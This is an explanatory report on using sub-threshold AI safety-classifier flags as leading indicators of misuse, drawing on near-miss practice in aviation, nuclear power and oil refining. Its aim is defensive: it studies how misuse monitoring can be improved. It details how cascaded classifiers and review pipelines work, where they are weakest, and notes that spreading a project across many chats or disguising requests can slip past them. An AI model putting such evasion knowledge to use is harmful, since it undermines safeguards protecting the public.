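# Using sub-threshold safety classifier flags as leading indicators of AI misuse

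## What is a sub-threshold safety flag?

A sub-threshold safety flag is a recorded detection of possible misuse that fell short of the threshold for a particular action, such as closing an account. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other chatbot companies run safety classifiers, which are models that score a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange for how likely it is to involve prohibited use, such as planning an attack or making a chemical weapon. When a score or a human reviewer's judgement reaches a threshold, the company may block the reply, close the account or tell the police. Each of these actions has its own threshold.

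Sub-threshold flags can far outnumber the cases in which a provider acts, and most probably mean nothing. Still, some people who go on to do serious harm may set off weaker flags first. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, hoping to find the causes of accidents before they happen. Whether AI providers should treat sub-threshold flags the same way depends partly on what a flag is, and the term is used for several quite different things.

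### From a score to an action

A classifier takes in text or an image and outputs numbers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, includes an example with a single frame from a war film. OpenAI's moderation model gives the frame a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which is enough for a flag, and about 0.001 for self-harm. It scores 0.38 for graphic violence, which doesn't produce a flag, but the output still includes the score, so developers can save it.

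OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules based on particular scores may then need recalibration. A score of 0.38 may therefore mean something different next year, which would make counts of such scores hard to compare over time.

Microsoft lets its business customers choose the threshold, so the same sentence can be blocked at one firm and produce only a sub-threshold flag at another. Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, describes a filter that sorts harmful content into low, medium and high severity. If a customer picks the "medium, high" setting, the filter detects low-severity content but lets it through. Customers with special approval can choose an "annotate only" mode, which returns the labels and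 blocks nothing. Microsoft's current *default safety policies* still include a configurable severity threshold.

Any threshold can produce false positives, which are harmless items that the classifier flags, and misses, which are harmful items that it doesn't flag. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises sensitivity but also produces more false positives. A better classifier can improve one without worsening the other. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, to guide human reviewers. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it found just as many abusive images in early tests with 48% fewer flags, which doubled the chance that any one flagged image was abusive. If an older tool flagged 100 images, 20 of them abusive, the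 new one would flag 52, including the same 20. Sensitivity would stay the same, false positives would drop from 80 to 32, and the abusive share of flagged images would rise from 20% to 38%, close to the reported doubling.

Accuracy also differs by subject. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports text results by category, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This number, between 0 and 1, summarizes how well a classifier finds harmful items without flagging harmless ones across all thresholds. Sexual content scores 0.950 and violence 0.875, but threatening harassment scores only 0.637 and instructions for self-harm 0.673. The tests date from September 2024, and part of the gap may come from the test data, since this measure tends to fall when harmful examples are scarce. Still, on these numbers, the classifier's scores are least reliable for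 threats and self-harm instructions, which are among the things a provider would most want to catch early.

### A two-stage cascade

Some providers use more than one classifier to decide whether to refuse a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so a first stage that needs less compute screens them all and passes on those that look suspicious. A stronger second stage examines only those exchanges, and its result determines whether Claude refuses.

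A flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low and tolerate many false positives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, compares this escalation to passing a customer's request up to a manager. An exchange is a cleared escalation if the first classifier flags it and the better second-stage classifier lets it through.

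An early version used two language models, the first about a third the size of the second, and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. For the final version Anthropic replaced the first model with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works from the numbers Claude already computes while writing a reply and so costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

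final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An escalation can still be cleared after a high probe score if the second classifier's score is low enough. Some cleared escalations fall just below the final threshold and others far below it, and a provider that records only "escalated, then cleared" loses that difference.

Anthropic tested the final version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a new system normally scores live traffic without affecting what users see. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table applies those rates to a million exchanges, next to the rates Cunningham and colleagues give for the version without probes.

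| Per 1,000,000 exchanges | Version without probes | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the first stage | 900,000 | 945,000 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| Flagged for refusal | 360 | 500 |
| Cleared escalations | about 99,600 | about 54,500 |

The final version has about 109 cleared escalations for every flag. Across the versions, cleared escalations fall by almost half while refusals rise. The versions guarded different models, so differences in traffic may explain some of this, but a new first stage with a new threshold could produce the same changes even if people asked the same things. A provider that plotted cleared escalations would have seen a steep and quite possibly meaningless drop.

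Many of the 500 flagged exchanges may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as the proportion of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two figures are nearly equal if almost every query is harmless, but neither gives the number of real would-be weapon makers among the 500. That number depends on the base rate, the share of all exchanges (or accounts) that are truly dangerous, whether flagged or not. If the base rate is ten in a million, at least 490 of the 500 flags are false positives, however good the classifier is. The 54,500 cleared escalations could include at most ten dangerous exchanges, or fewer than one in 5,000. The base rate similarly limits positive predictive value, the share of flagged accounts that are truly dangerous.

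### From a flag to the police

Anthropic's cascade ends in an automatic refusal, but a flag about possible violence can go through many more stages, most of them handled by people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems pick out accounts or conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones. Trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case or give it low priority, send it for more detailed review, or find that the user broke the rules.

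If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end there. In a smaller number, which show signs of potentially serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the level of risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is its referral threshold. OpenAI describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

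An account's activity can meet the threshold for a ban but not the threshold for referral to police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes one such case, in which OpenAI banned an account but did not alert police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for that failure to alert them.

OpenAI has since added steps between doing nothing and imposing a ban. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the chat shows signs that someone is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. The pause is a small example of using sub-threshold flags, because OpenAI counts the ended chats and acts on the total, though no single one is enough to trigger a pause.

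### Which flags resemble near misses?

The word "flag" covers at least three situations. A score can fall below the blocking threshold, as the war-film frame's score for graphic violence did. A stronger classifier can clear content that a weaker one escalated. Or a human reviewer can find something concerning in a case but decide that it does not warrant a ban or a call to the police.

*Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, a guide to monitoring AI systems from the research organisation RAND, describes monitoring as a way to detect "misuse patterns or near misses" but does not define near misses. For an event to be a near miss, harm must have been possible. A dropped wrench that lands beside a worker qualifies because it could have hit the worker, but a film still with a middling score could not have hurt anyone. A score below the blocking threshold shows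 that some content resembles prohibited content to some degree, which is only very indirect evidence of danger.

Among sub-threshold flags, the cases that a person has reviewed most closely resemble the events that an airline wants its pilots to report. The reviewer has read the conversation in context and found some ground for concern, but decided against a ban or a referral, and that judgement might have gone the other way. If the user did mean harm, the provider had the evidence and did not act on it, and if no harm followed, that was because of luck or somebody else's actions.

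Most cleared escalations are presumably false alarms that Anthropic accepted when it set a low first threshold, such as students' chemistry homework or a question about pesticides. A few may be real attempts at misuse that the second stage wrongly cleared, and those would be near misses or worse. Nothing in the record separates the two, because the system's best available judgement was that both were harmless.

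The wrench case also differs because everyone on the building site knows that the wrench missed, whereas a provider that lets an exchange through usually never learns what the user did with the answer, so the "and did not" half of the definition is an assumption.

A blocked request differs from a near miss because its score crossed the threshold and the safeguard worked as designed, so preventing harm did not depend on luck. Counting blocks is useful because it shows how often people test the safeguard, while near misses are mainly useful for revealing gaps in it. Users also notice a refusal and can rephrase or go elsewhere, whereas a request that is escalated and then cleared gets what looks like an ordinary reply. The same request can, however, be above one threshold and below another. If Claude refuses a request but the user's account stays open, the request is a block and also, with respect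 to a ban, a sub-threshold flag.

### Exchanges, accounts and whole services

The figures so far count exchanges, meaning one prompt and its reply or a short run of them. For an exchange, a provider wants to know whether to answer. For an account, it wants to know whether the user is moving towards serious misuse, and for the whole service, whether misuse is growing overall. Evidence that flags are informative at one of these levels does not show that they are informative at the others.

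OpenAI's reason for looking beyond single exchanges is that a message can seem harmless by itself while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. The share with an escalation is also higher for accounts than for exchanges. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, if escalations fell on exchanges at random, an account with 20 exchanges would have a 68% chance of at least one (1 − 0.945²⁰), and an account with 50 exchanges would have a 94% chance. The true shares are lower because escalations must cluster, since some people ask about chemistry all day and others never do. Even so, the fact that an account has had an escalation is close to worthless as a warning for heavy users, so a useful warning has to depend on the number, severity or sequence of escalations.

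The raw count for the whole service needs to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity over which events are counted, such as hours worked in a factory or exchanges processed by a chatbot. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison, and no figure for an earlier quarter. The 200 could reflect more violence, more users, a lower referral threshold or better detection. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not listed the measures the report will contain.

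### Indicators and precursors

Safety engineers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm after it has occurred, such as deaths, poisonings or attacks. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs and helps to predict it. Many things happen before an attack without helping to predict it, so calling a measure a leading indicator requires evidence that it helps to predict harm.

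Here, the flags are meant to predict serious incidents, meaning misuse that led to grave real-world harm or would have done so without outside intervention. This definition includes plots that police break up after a referral. If it excluded them, a provider that was good at referrals would appear to have flags that predict nothing. Each study must still fix its exact definition in advance, or researchers could stretch it afterwards to fit whatever the flags picked up.

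"Precursor" is a stronger term than "leading indicator" because it refers to an event that lies on a causal path to a serious incident and makes that incident more likely. Obtaining working instructions for a weapon is a precursor to its use because the instructions help a person carry it out. Repeatedly asking about past mass killers might predict violence without contributing to it, if the same fixation produces both. A count of those questions could then serve as a leading indicator, although no single question would be a precursor. In either case, the flag is a more or less accurate record of something a person did, so any precursor would be the conduct it records.

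## How do high-hazard industries use near misses?

Engineers use near misses to learn how defences fail and, sometimes, to forecast how often accidents will happen. They can start learning from a single well-described event, but to forecast they need a fairly complete count of near misses and a known relationship between near misses and accidents, which are much harder to get. Airlines, nuclear plants and oil refineries in the United States all record near misses, but their records don't serve both purposes equally well.

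### Confidential reports in aviation

In 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control, descended too soon and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System partly to this crash. NASA runs the system, and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it.

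The FAA first tried to collect reports itself in 1975. After six months it had none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, and the pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the reports. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in 1976 and has since collected more than 2 million reports.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant can send NASA an account of something unsafe that they did or saw. Analysts remove identifying details, code the account by type of event and add it to a public database. NASA also alerts people who can correct a problem and uses the reports for a newsletter and research, according to its *Program Briefing*. It does not order repairs or check whether anyone has made them. Connell explains that any appearance of taking sides could make people less willing to report.

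Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. According to AVweb's *NASA Forms*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the breach was inadvertent and not criminal and the pilot reported it within 10 days. NASA (2021) adds that the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and that the protection does not cover cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence.

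Near-miss reports are good for learning because the events are frequent and the crew is alive to explain what happened. The crew can describe what confused them and how they noticed the mistake and recovered, which an accident investigator often has to guess.

The FAA advises against using the number of near-miss reports to work out distributions or trends. NASA does not investigate most reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Some people have never heard of the reporting system, while others report mainly to limit their own blame. If reports of missed altitudes doubled, pilots might be making twice as many mistakes, or an airline might have urged its crews to report them. Nobody could tell which from the count alone, but an engineer reading the reports might still find that a confusing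 chart had caused several of the mistakes.

### Core-damage probabilities in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme estimates how close each event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core.

Nuclear plant operators must report any failure or degradation of a safety function to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant, so they can easily tell when an operator fails to report. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The NRC therefore has a far more complete count of near misses than NASA does.

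Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports and screen out about 85% of them. An NRC analyst examines the rest, using a computer model of the particular plant if necessary, and a second analyst checks the work. If the result exceeds the threshold for a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment. In 2024, operators filed 165 reports, analysts examined 24 of the events, and nine were precursors; a tenth came from an inspection (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

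The calculation depends on whether something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power. If it did, the analyst treats that event as certain and calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures observed)

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a plant loses outside power and has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken, the analyst changes its failure probability from 0.02 to 1, and the result rises 50-fold to 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000. Real models have many more branches and allow for faults that disable both generators at once. The NRC also calculated 2 in 1,000 for a broadly similar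 real event at the Catawba plant in 1996.

Often a safeguard is broken for months and nothing happens to test it. The analyst then calculates how much the broken safeguard raised the probability of core damage over that period, by subtracting the plant's normal core damage probability (CDP) for a period of the same length:

ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

If the generator in the example was broken for three months, and the plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average, the chance of losing it during those months was about 0.005. The CCDP for the period is 0.005 × 0.002, or 10 in a million, which is 9.8 in a million higher than the normal CDP of 0.2 in a million.

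The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the cut-off at 1 in 1,000,000 for a precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. For initiating events, the precursor cut-off can be higher at plants where certain standard faults already carry a risk above 1 in 1,000,000. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor. Analysts calculated a conditional core damage probability of 6 in 1,000,000, but Waterford's cut-off was 18 in 1,000,000, so the fire was not a precursor. The NRC still published its reasons for screening the event out. An AI provider could likewise publish its reasons for clearing a sample of escalations, though there are far too many to cover them all.

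### The Davis-Besse reactor

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A cavity had formed in the lid around one nozzle, and over about 16.5 square inches only a stainless-steel lining still held in the reactor's cooling water.

The operator found two more problems later that year. Debris and unsuitable coatings could have blocked the sump, where spilled water collects after a leak so that pumps can send it back over the core. Debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. None of this caused an accident. The lining held, and the problems did not affect the containment building or the metal cladding around the fuel.

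NRC (2004) modeled the three problems together. Analysts raised the probabilities of a vessel leak, a sump failure and pump failures, and calculated an increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) of 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor. The analysis was preliminary, but the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors has the same figure. When analysts varied one major assumption at a time, the result ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100.

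The NRC also rated each problem separately. It rated the lid red, the most serious category, which starts at 1 in 10,000. It rated the sump yellow, the next category down, and the pumps white, which covers 1 to 10 in a million. The combined figure was much higher than the separate ones because a working sump and pumps might have kept the core cool after a leak, but Davis-Besse's were weak too.

There were earlier signs in 1999, when the plant had to clean its containment air coolers nine times after several years of not needing to. FirstEnergy, the operator, saw reddish-brown discolouration and thought that the coolers themselves were corroding. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it later acknowledged that the problems were "all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". A provider might similarly fear overlooking the combined significance of a dozen flags on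 one account, each with a plausible innocent explanation. However, the NRC could combine its findings because engineers know how a leaking vessel and a blocked sump interact. Nobody has an equivalent model of how a question about poisons relates to an angry message about an employer a month later.

### What the NRC can forecast

Roughly speaking, the NRC estimates how often reactor cores will suffer severe damage by adding up the precursors' probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation. Sattison reports an estimate of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 in 10,000, about one-fourteenth as high. The number of precursors per year had not fallen, so a simple count would not have shown the improvement. The events were less dangerous, partly because operators had made some systems more reliable and added protective features after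 Three Mile Island.

More recent figures show the same weakness in counting. Hunter lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carries roughly 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

Even these weighted figures are hard to compare over long periods because the NRC has repeatedly changed its screening rules and models. Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports up to 1997. Anthropic's cleared escalations are hard to compare even over a much shorter period, since they nearly halved between two versions of one system.

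The programme is also useful for learning. Hunter found 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, equalling the programme's record. The rise is not statistically significant over the decade, but a plant manager can have the generators inspected without waiting for a significant trend.

### Four tiers in oil refining

The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, publishes Recommended Practice 754, a standard for measuring safety in refineries and petrochemical plants. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) traces the standard to the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. API (2026) announced the fourth edition in August, with updated cost limits and better guidance on assessing releases that do not catch fire.

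The standard sorts events and measurements into four tiers. Most of the examples below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body. The guide follows an older edition of the standard, so the exact limits may have changed. The Tier 4 example comes from *ANSI / API RP-754* (2012), a presentation by Keim, who helped draft the standard.

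| Tier | What it covers | Example | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | Ten barrels of petrol leak onto concrete within an hour | Public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak leads to a fire that costs the company $50,000 | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens as designed when pressure rises | The company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Share of staff who complete safety training on schedule | The company |

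To compare their safety records, companies divide Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts by hours worked and multiply by 200,000, which is about the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures vary too much between plants for such comparisons. The definition of an excursion from safe limits depends on the equipment, just as the meaning of a 0.38 score depends on the classifier.

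A plant counts a demand on a safety system as a Tier 3 event whether the system works or fails. By the same logic, a refused request for weapon instructions would be a Tier 3 event, even though it is not a near miss in the stricter sense. Engineers count the successes because, if tests have shown how often a system fails, managers can use the total number of demands to roughly forecast failures. For example, a valve that fails once in 100 demands will fail about once a year if the plant relies on it 100 times a year, and about once a decade if the plant relies on it ten times a year.

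Without such a failure rate, Tier 3 counts are better for learning than for forecasting. CCPS advises companies to treat a large or growing number of near misses as a warning. But it also says that reports tend to rise when a company first introduces a near-miss programme, and that this is a good sign because staff are paying more attention. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell whether a rise is a warning or a good sign. CCPS also recommends checking that minor events far outnumber serious ones, an idea that goes back to Herbert Heinrich's disputed accident ratios.

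The time period matters too. If the same ten barrels of petrol leak over two weeks, the event is no longer in Tier 1 or 2, because the leak never exceeds the hourly limit. The company may record it in Tier 3 or not at all. Similarly, a user who spreads a dangerous project over 50 short chats could stay below a provider's threshold for single exchanges.

### Weighting a flag by the safeguards that remain

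Software records flags automatically, so providers, unlike NASA, don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But a flag doesn't include an honest account from the person involved. A user who meant harm won't supply one, but a provider's reviewer who nearly referred a case to the police could write down what seemed worrying and why the case fell short of a referral. Like pilots, reviewers would probably need some assurance that an honest account would not count against them.

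The NRC's method suggests a way to weight flags instead of counting them all equally. Suppose a user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Anthropic's first-stage probe escalates the exchange, the second classifier clears it and Claude answers. The probability that this exchange leads to a serious incident is roughly:

weight = P(intent) × P(help) × P(no later safeguard works) × P(success)

Intent means the user wants to cause serious harm. Help means the answer brings the user materially closer to causing it. Later safeguards include account reviews, suppliers who refuse to sell laboratory materials, and the police. Success means the user can carry out the plan if nobody stops them. Each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold.

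Suppose that one of the 54,500 cleared escalations in a million exchanges is dangerous. P(intent) for a typical case is then 1 in 54,500. Multiplying this by invented probabilities of 0.1 for help, 0.3 for the failure of later safeguards and 0.01 for success gives a weight of about 5.5 in a billion.

A provider knows none of these four probabilities well. Help is the easiest to estimate, because specialists can read the answer and judge its usefulness. Hired testers could measure how often the provider's own reviewers catch people the classifiers missed, but not how often a supplier or a worried relative would. Success depends on skill, money and persistence, and the provider may learn little about any of them from a chat. Intent is probably the hardest to estimate, because a classifier's score does not show what share of the people writing such texts mean harm.

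These errors multiply, so if each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the weight could be 81 times too high or too low. The NRC's range for Davis-Besse was much narrower, with the top 15 times the bottom, but it would have been wider if analysts had varied several assumptions together.

The safeguards may also fail together. Nuclear engineers have to allow for this too, but AI misuse adds a user who is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards. A user who disguises a request well enough to fool one classifier has a better than average chance of fooling the next one, and perhaps a human reviewer as well. A provider that multiplied the safeguards' average failure rates would therefore underestimate the danger from the users it worries about most.

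The weights may still be useful for deciding which flags a person should read first. If one answer contains a working laboratory procedure and another a textbook definition, the difference in P(help) could be enormous. If the two users are otherwise similar, the unknown probabilities largely cancel out when the answers are compared. The provider can learn from this comparison but can't use it to predict how many attacks to expect.

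The NRC's approach to broken equipment applies better to AI misuse. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that providers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it does not pose national security risks. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Proof that a disguised request gets past the classifiers would qualify, but an ordinary cleared escalation would not. Ortega argues that nuclear power and aviation are suitable templates because their worst accidents, like the worst misuse of AI, could kill thousands of people. Similar severity does not make near misses equally informative, but the definition is practical because it focuses on safeguards, which a provider can test, rather than users' intentions, which it mostly can't.

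Suppose a classifier that normally catches nine out of ten dangerous requests stops working for a day. Ten times as many dangerous requests get past it as on a normal day with the same traffic. That ratio is the same whether there are ten dangerous requests that day or 1,000, so the provider can compare this failure with others of the same classifier without knowing how common dangerous requests are. But the provider does need to know that the nine-in-ten figure, which comes from tests, also holds for real attackers.

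## Does Heinrich's pyramid hold up?

The usual argument for collecting near misses goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company. In his 1931 book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a pyramid with the harmless accidents at the bottom, and many have concluded that they can prevent deaths by getting rid of minor accidents.

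The pyramid combines three claims. The first is that harmless, minor and serious accidents occur in a fixed ratio. The second, called the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. The third, which matters most to a manager, is that halving a company's minor accidents will also halve its serious ones. Evidence for a fixed ratio doesn't establish the other two claims. For example, a town might have one murder for every 300 bicycle thefts every year, but better bicycle locks wouldn't prevent any murders.

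### Heinrich's lost data

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his files are missing. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) says he asked Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, whether he had found the original research. Petersen replied that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from.

According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. But Manuele connects those cases with a different figure, Heinrich's claim that workers' unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents. The first three editions of Heinrich's book cite only "a most interesting and absorbing study" for the 300:29:1 ratio. The fourth, published in 1959, adds that the study covered more than 5,000 cases. If those cases matched the ratio, about 4,500 of them were accidents without injuries,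 and Manuele doubts that many companies kept files on such accidents in the 1920s. Heinrich wrote that there were few data even on minor injuries.

Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents also changed. In 1931 they all had "the same cause". In the second edition they were similar accidents of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. He gave no new data to explain the changes. Manuele points out that under the later wording, by Heinrich's ratio, a builder who steps backwards through a hole on the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

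Many people who cite the pyramid also misread its top. Heinrich counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and he noted that most such injuries were not deaths or even fractures. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that his company's one death and 30 injuries with days off work in a year confirmed the ratio. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases belong at the top. His figures don't include a ratio of near misses to deaths.

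The missing files also make it hard to prove Heinrich wrong. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, notes that nobody has been able to verify or categorically refute the findings, and reports that Paul Difford made the same point in a reply to Manuele. Difford did not defend the pyramid as most managers use it, though. He too rejected a universal ratio and doubted that cutting minor injuries would cut major ones in proportion.

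### A different ratio in every industry

Other researchers have since produced their own ratios. The table uses figures that Rebbitt collected, and the last four rows come from a British government study published in 1994. The last column includes accidents that only damaged property.

| Study or industry | Serious event counted | Lesser injuries per serious event | Events without injury per serious event |
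|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 29 | 300 |
| Bird and Germain, 1969 | Major injury | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | Major injury | 19 | 175 |
| Tye, 1975 | Death | 53 | 480 |
| Food manufacture | Reportable injury | 5 | 48 |
| Construction | Reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |
| Oil production | Reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| Hospital | Reportable injury | 10 | 195 |

Construction had about 74 times as many no-injury events per reportable injury as food manufacture. Some of that gap must come from differences in the work, and some from differences in what people recorded. Ratios also change over time. In British labour surveys, there were 12 lesser injuries for every major one in 1990 and 20 in 1995–96.

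All of these pyramids are wider at the bottom, but that is weak support for Heinrich because most kinds of harmful event are more often minor than severe. A wide base is compatible with almost any theory of what causes accidents, and it doesn't give managers a number they can use for forecasting.

### Do minor and serious accidents share causes?

Heinrich wrote that the main causes of no-injury accidents are usually identical to those of major injuries. The 1980 edition of his book dropped this idea. According to *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002), that edition said the idea confused what makes accidents frequent with what makes them severe.

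Wright thought nobody had tested the hypothesis properly, and tried to do so with 240 incidents from one British railway company. Some had killed or injured people, some had only caused damage, and the rest were near misses. They came from management reports and from a confidential scheme through which train drivers could report problems. Wright coded each incident for 21 possible causal factors, such as poor training or a lapse of attention, and compared how often each factor appeared at each level of severity. Only three factors differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Wright called this "qualified support" for common causes.

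Wright assigned 750 causal codes, an average of about 12 for each factor at each level of severity. With so few, only large differences would be statistically significant, so some of the 18 apparently similar factors may differ too.

Other railway research supports the same conclusion. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents with near misses at one company, and later studies cite Wright and van der Schaaf's work as evidence that the two have consistent causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined cases in which Dutch trains passed a red signal, and found the same pattern of causes in the accidents and the near misses.

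But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) studied fatal and non-fatal accidents and found that their causes differed by severity. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) contrast this result with the railway one and treat the question as open.

The two results may be compatible. When a train passes a red signal, the driver's mistake can be the same whether or not the train hits something. But a study that compares all the accidents in an industry mixes hazards that can kill with hazards that mostly cause minor injuries. Linda Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents, described in *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), supports this reading. She concluded that frequent, mild incidents reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard.

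American mining records show how much the hazards can differ between levels of severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most common types of accident at each level from 2000 to 2012, and the table gives some of them. If a type is missing from a top ten, its share is no higher than the tenth type's.

| Type of accident | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
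|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | 0.2% at most |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 25% | 0.2% at most |
| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling material | 1.3% at most | 34% | 0.2% at most |

A mine manager who studied only the most common injuries would learn a lot about lifting and carrying but very little about fatal truck accidents. Near-miss reports are no better a guide to those accidents, because mines are legally required to report unplanned roof falls but not trucks that narrowly miss someone.

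These are types of accident, however, not deeper causes. Bad supervision could lead to both a strained back and a fatal truck accident. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) states the hypothesis more broadly, as the idea that similar networks of factors contribute to near misses and to harm. This version is more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any two accidents at the same company will share some management failing.

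### Injuries fell and deaths didn't

If every American mine had prevented all injuries from handling material between 2000 and 2012, injuries with lost or restricted days would have fallen by a third, but deaths would have fallen by at most 1.3%. So preventing many minor injuries can leave the number of deaths almost unchanged.

National figures show a similar pattern. *Preventing death on the job* (Nash, 2008) reports that every major measure of non-fatal injury at American workplaces had declined since 2003. But the number of deaths rose between 2003 and 2006, and the death rate stayed the same. Manuele found a milder version of the pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims over $50,000 became less frequent, but the drop was only about a fifth as large as for claims under $2,000.

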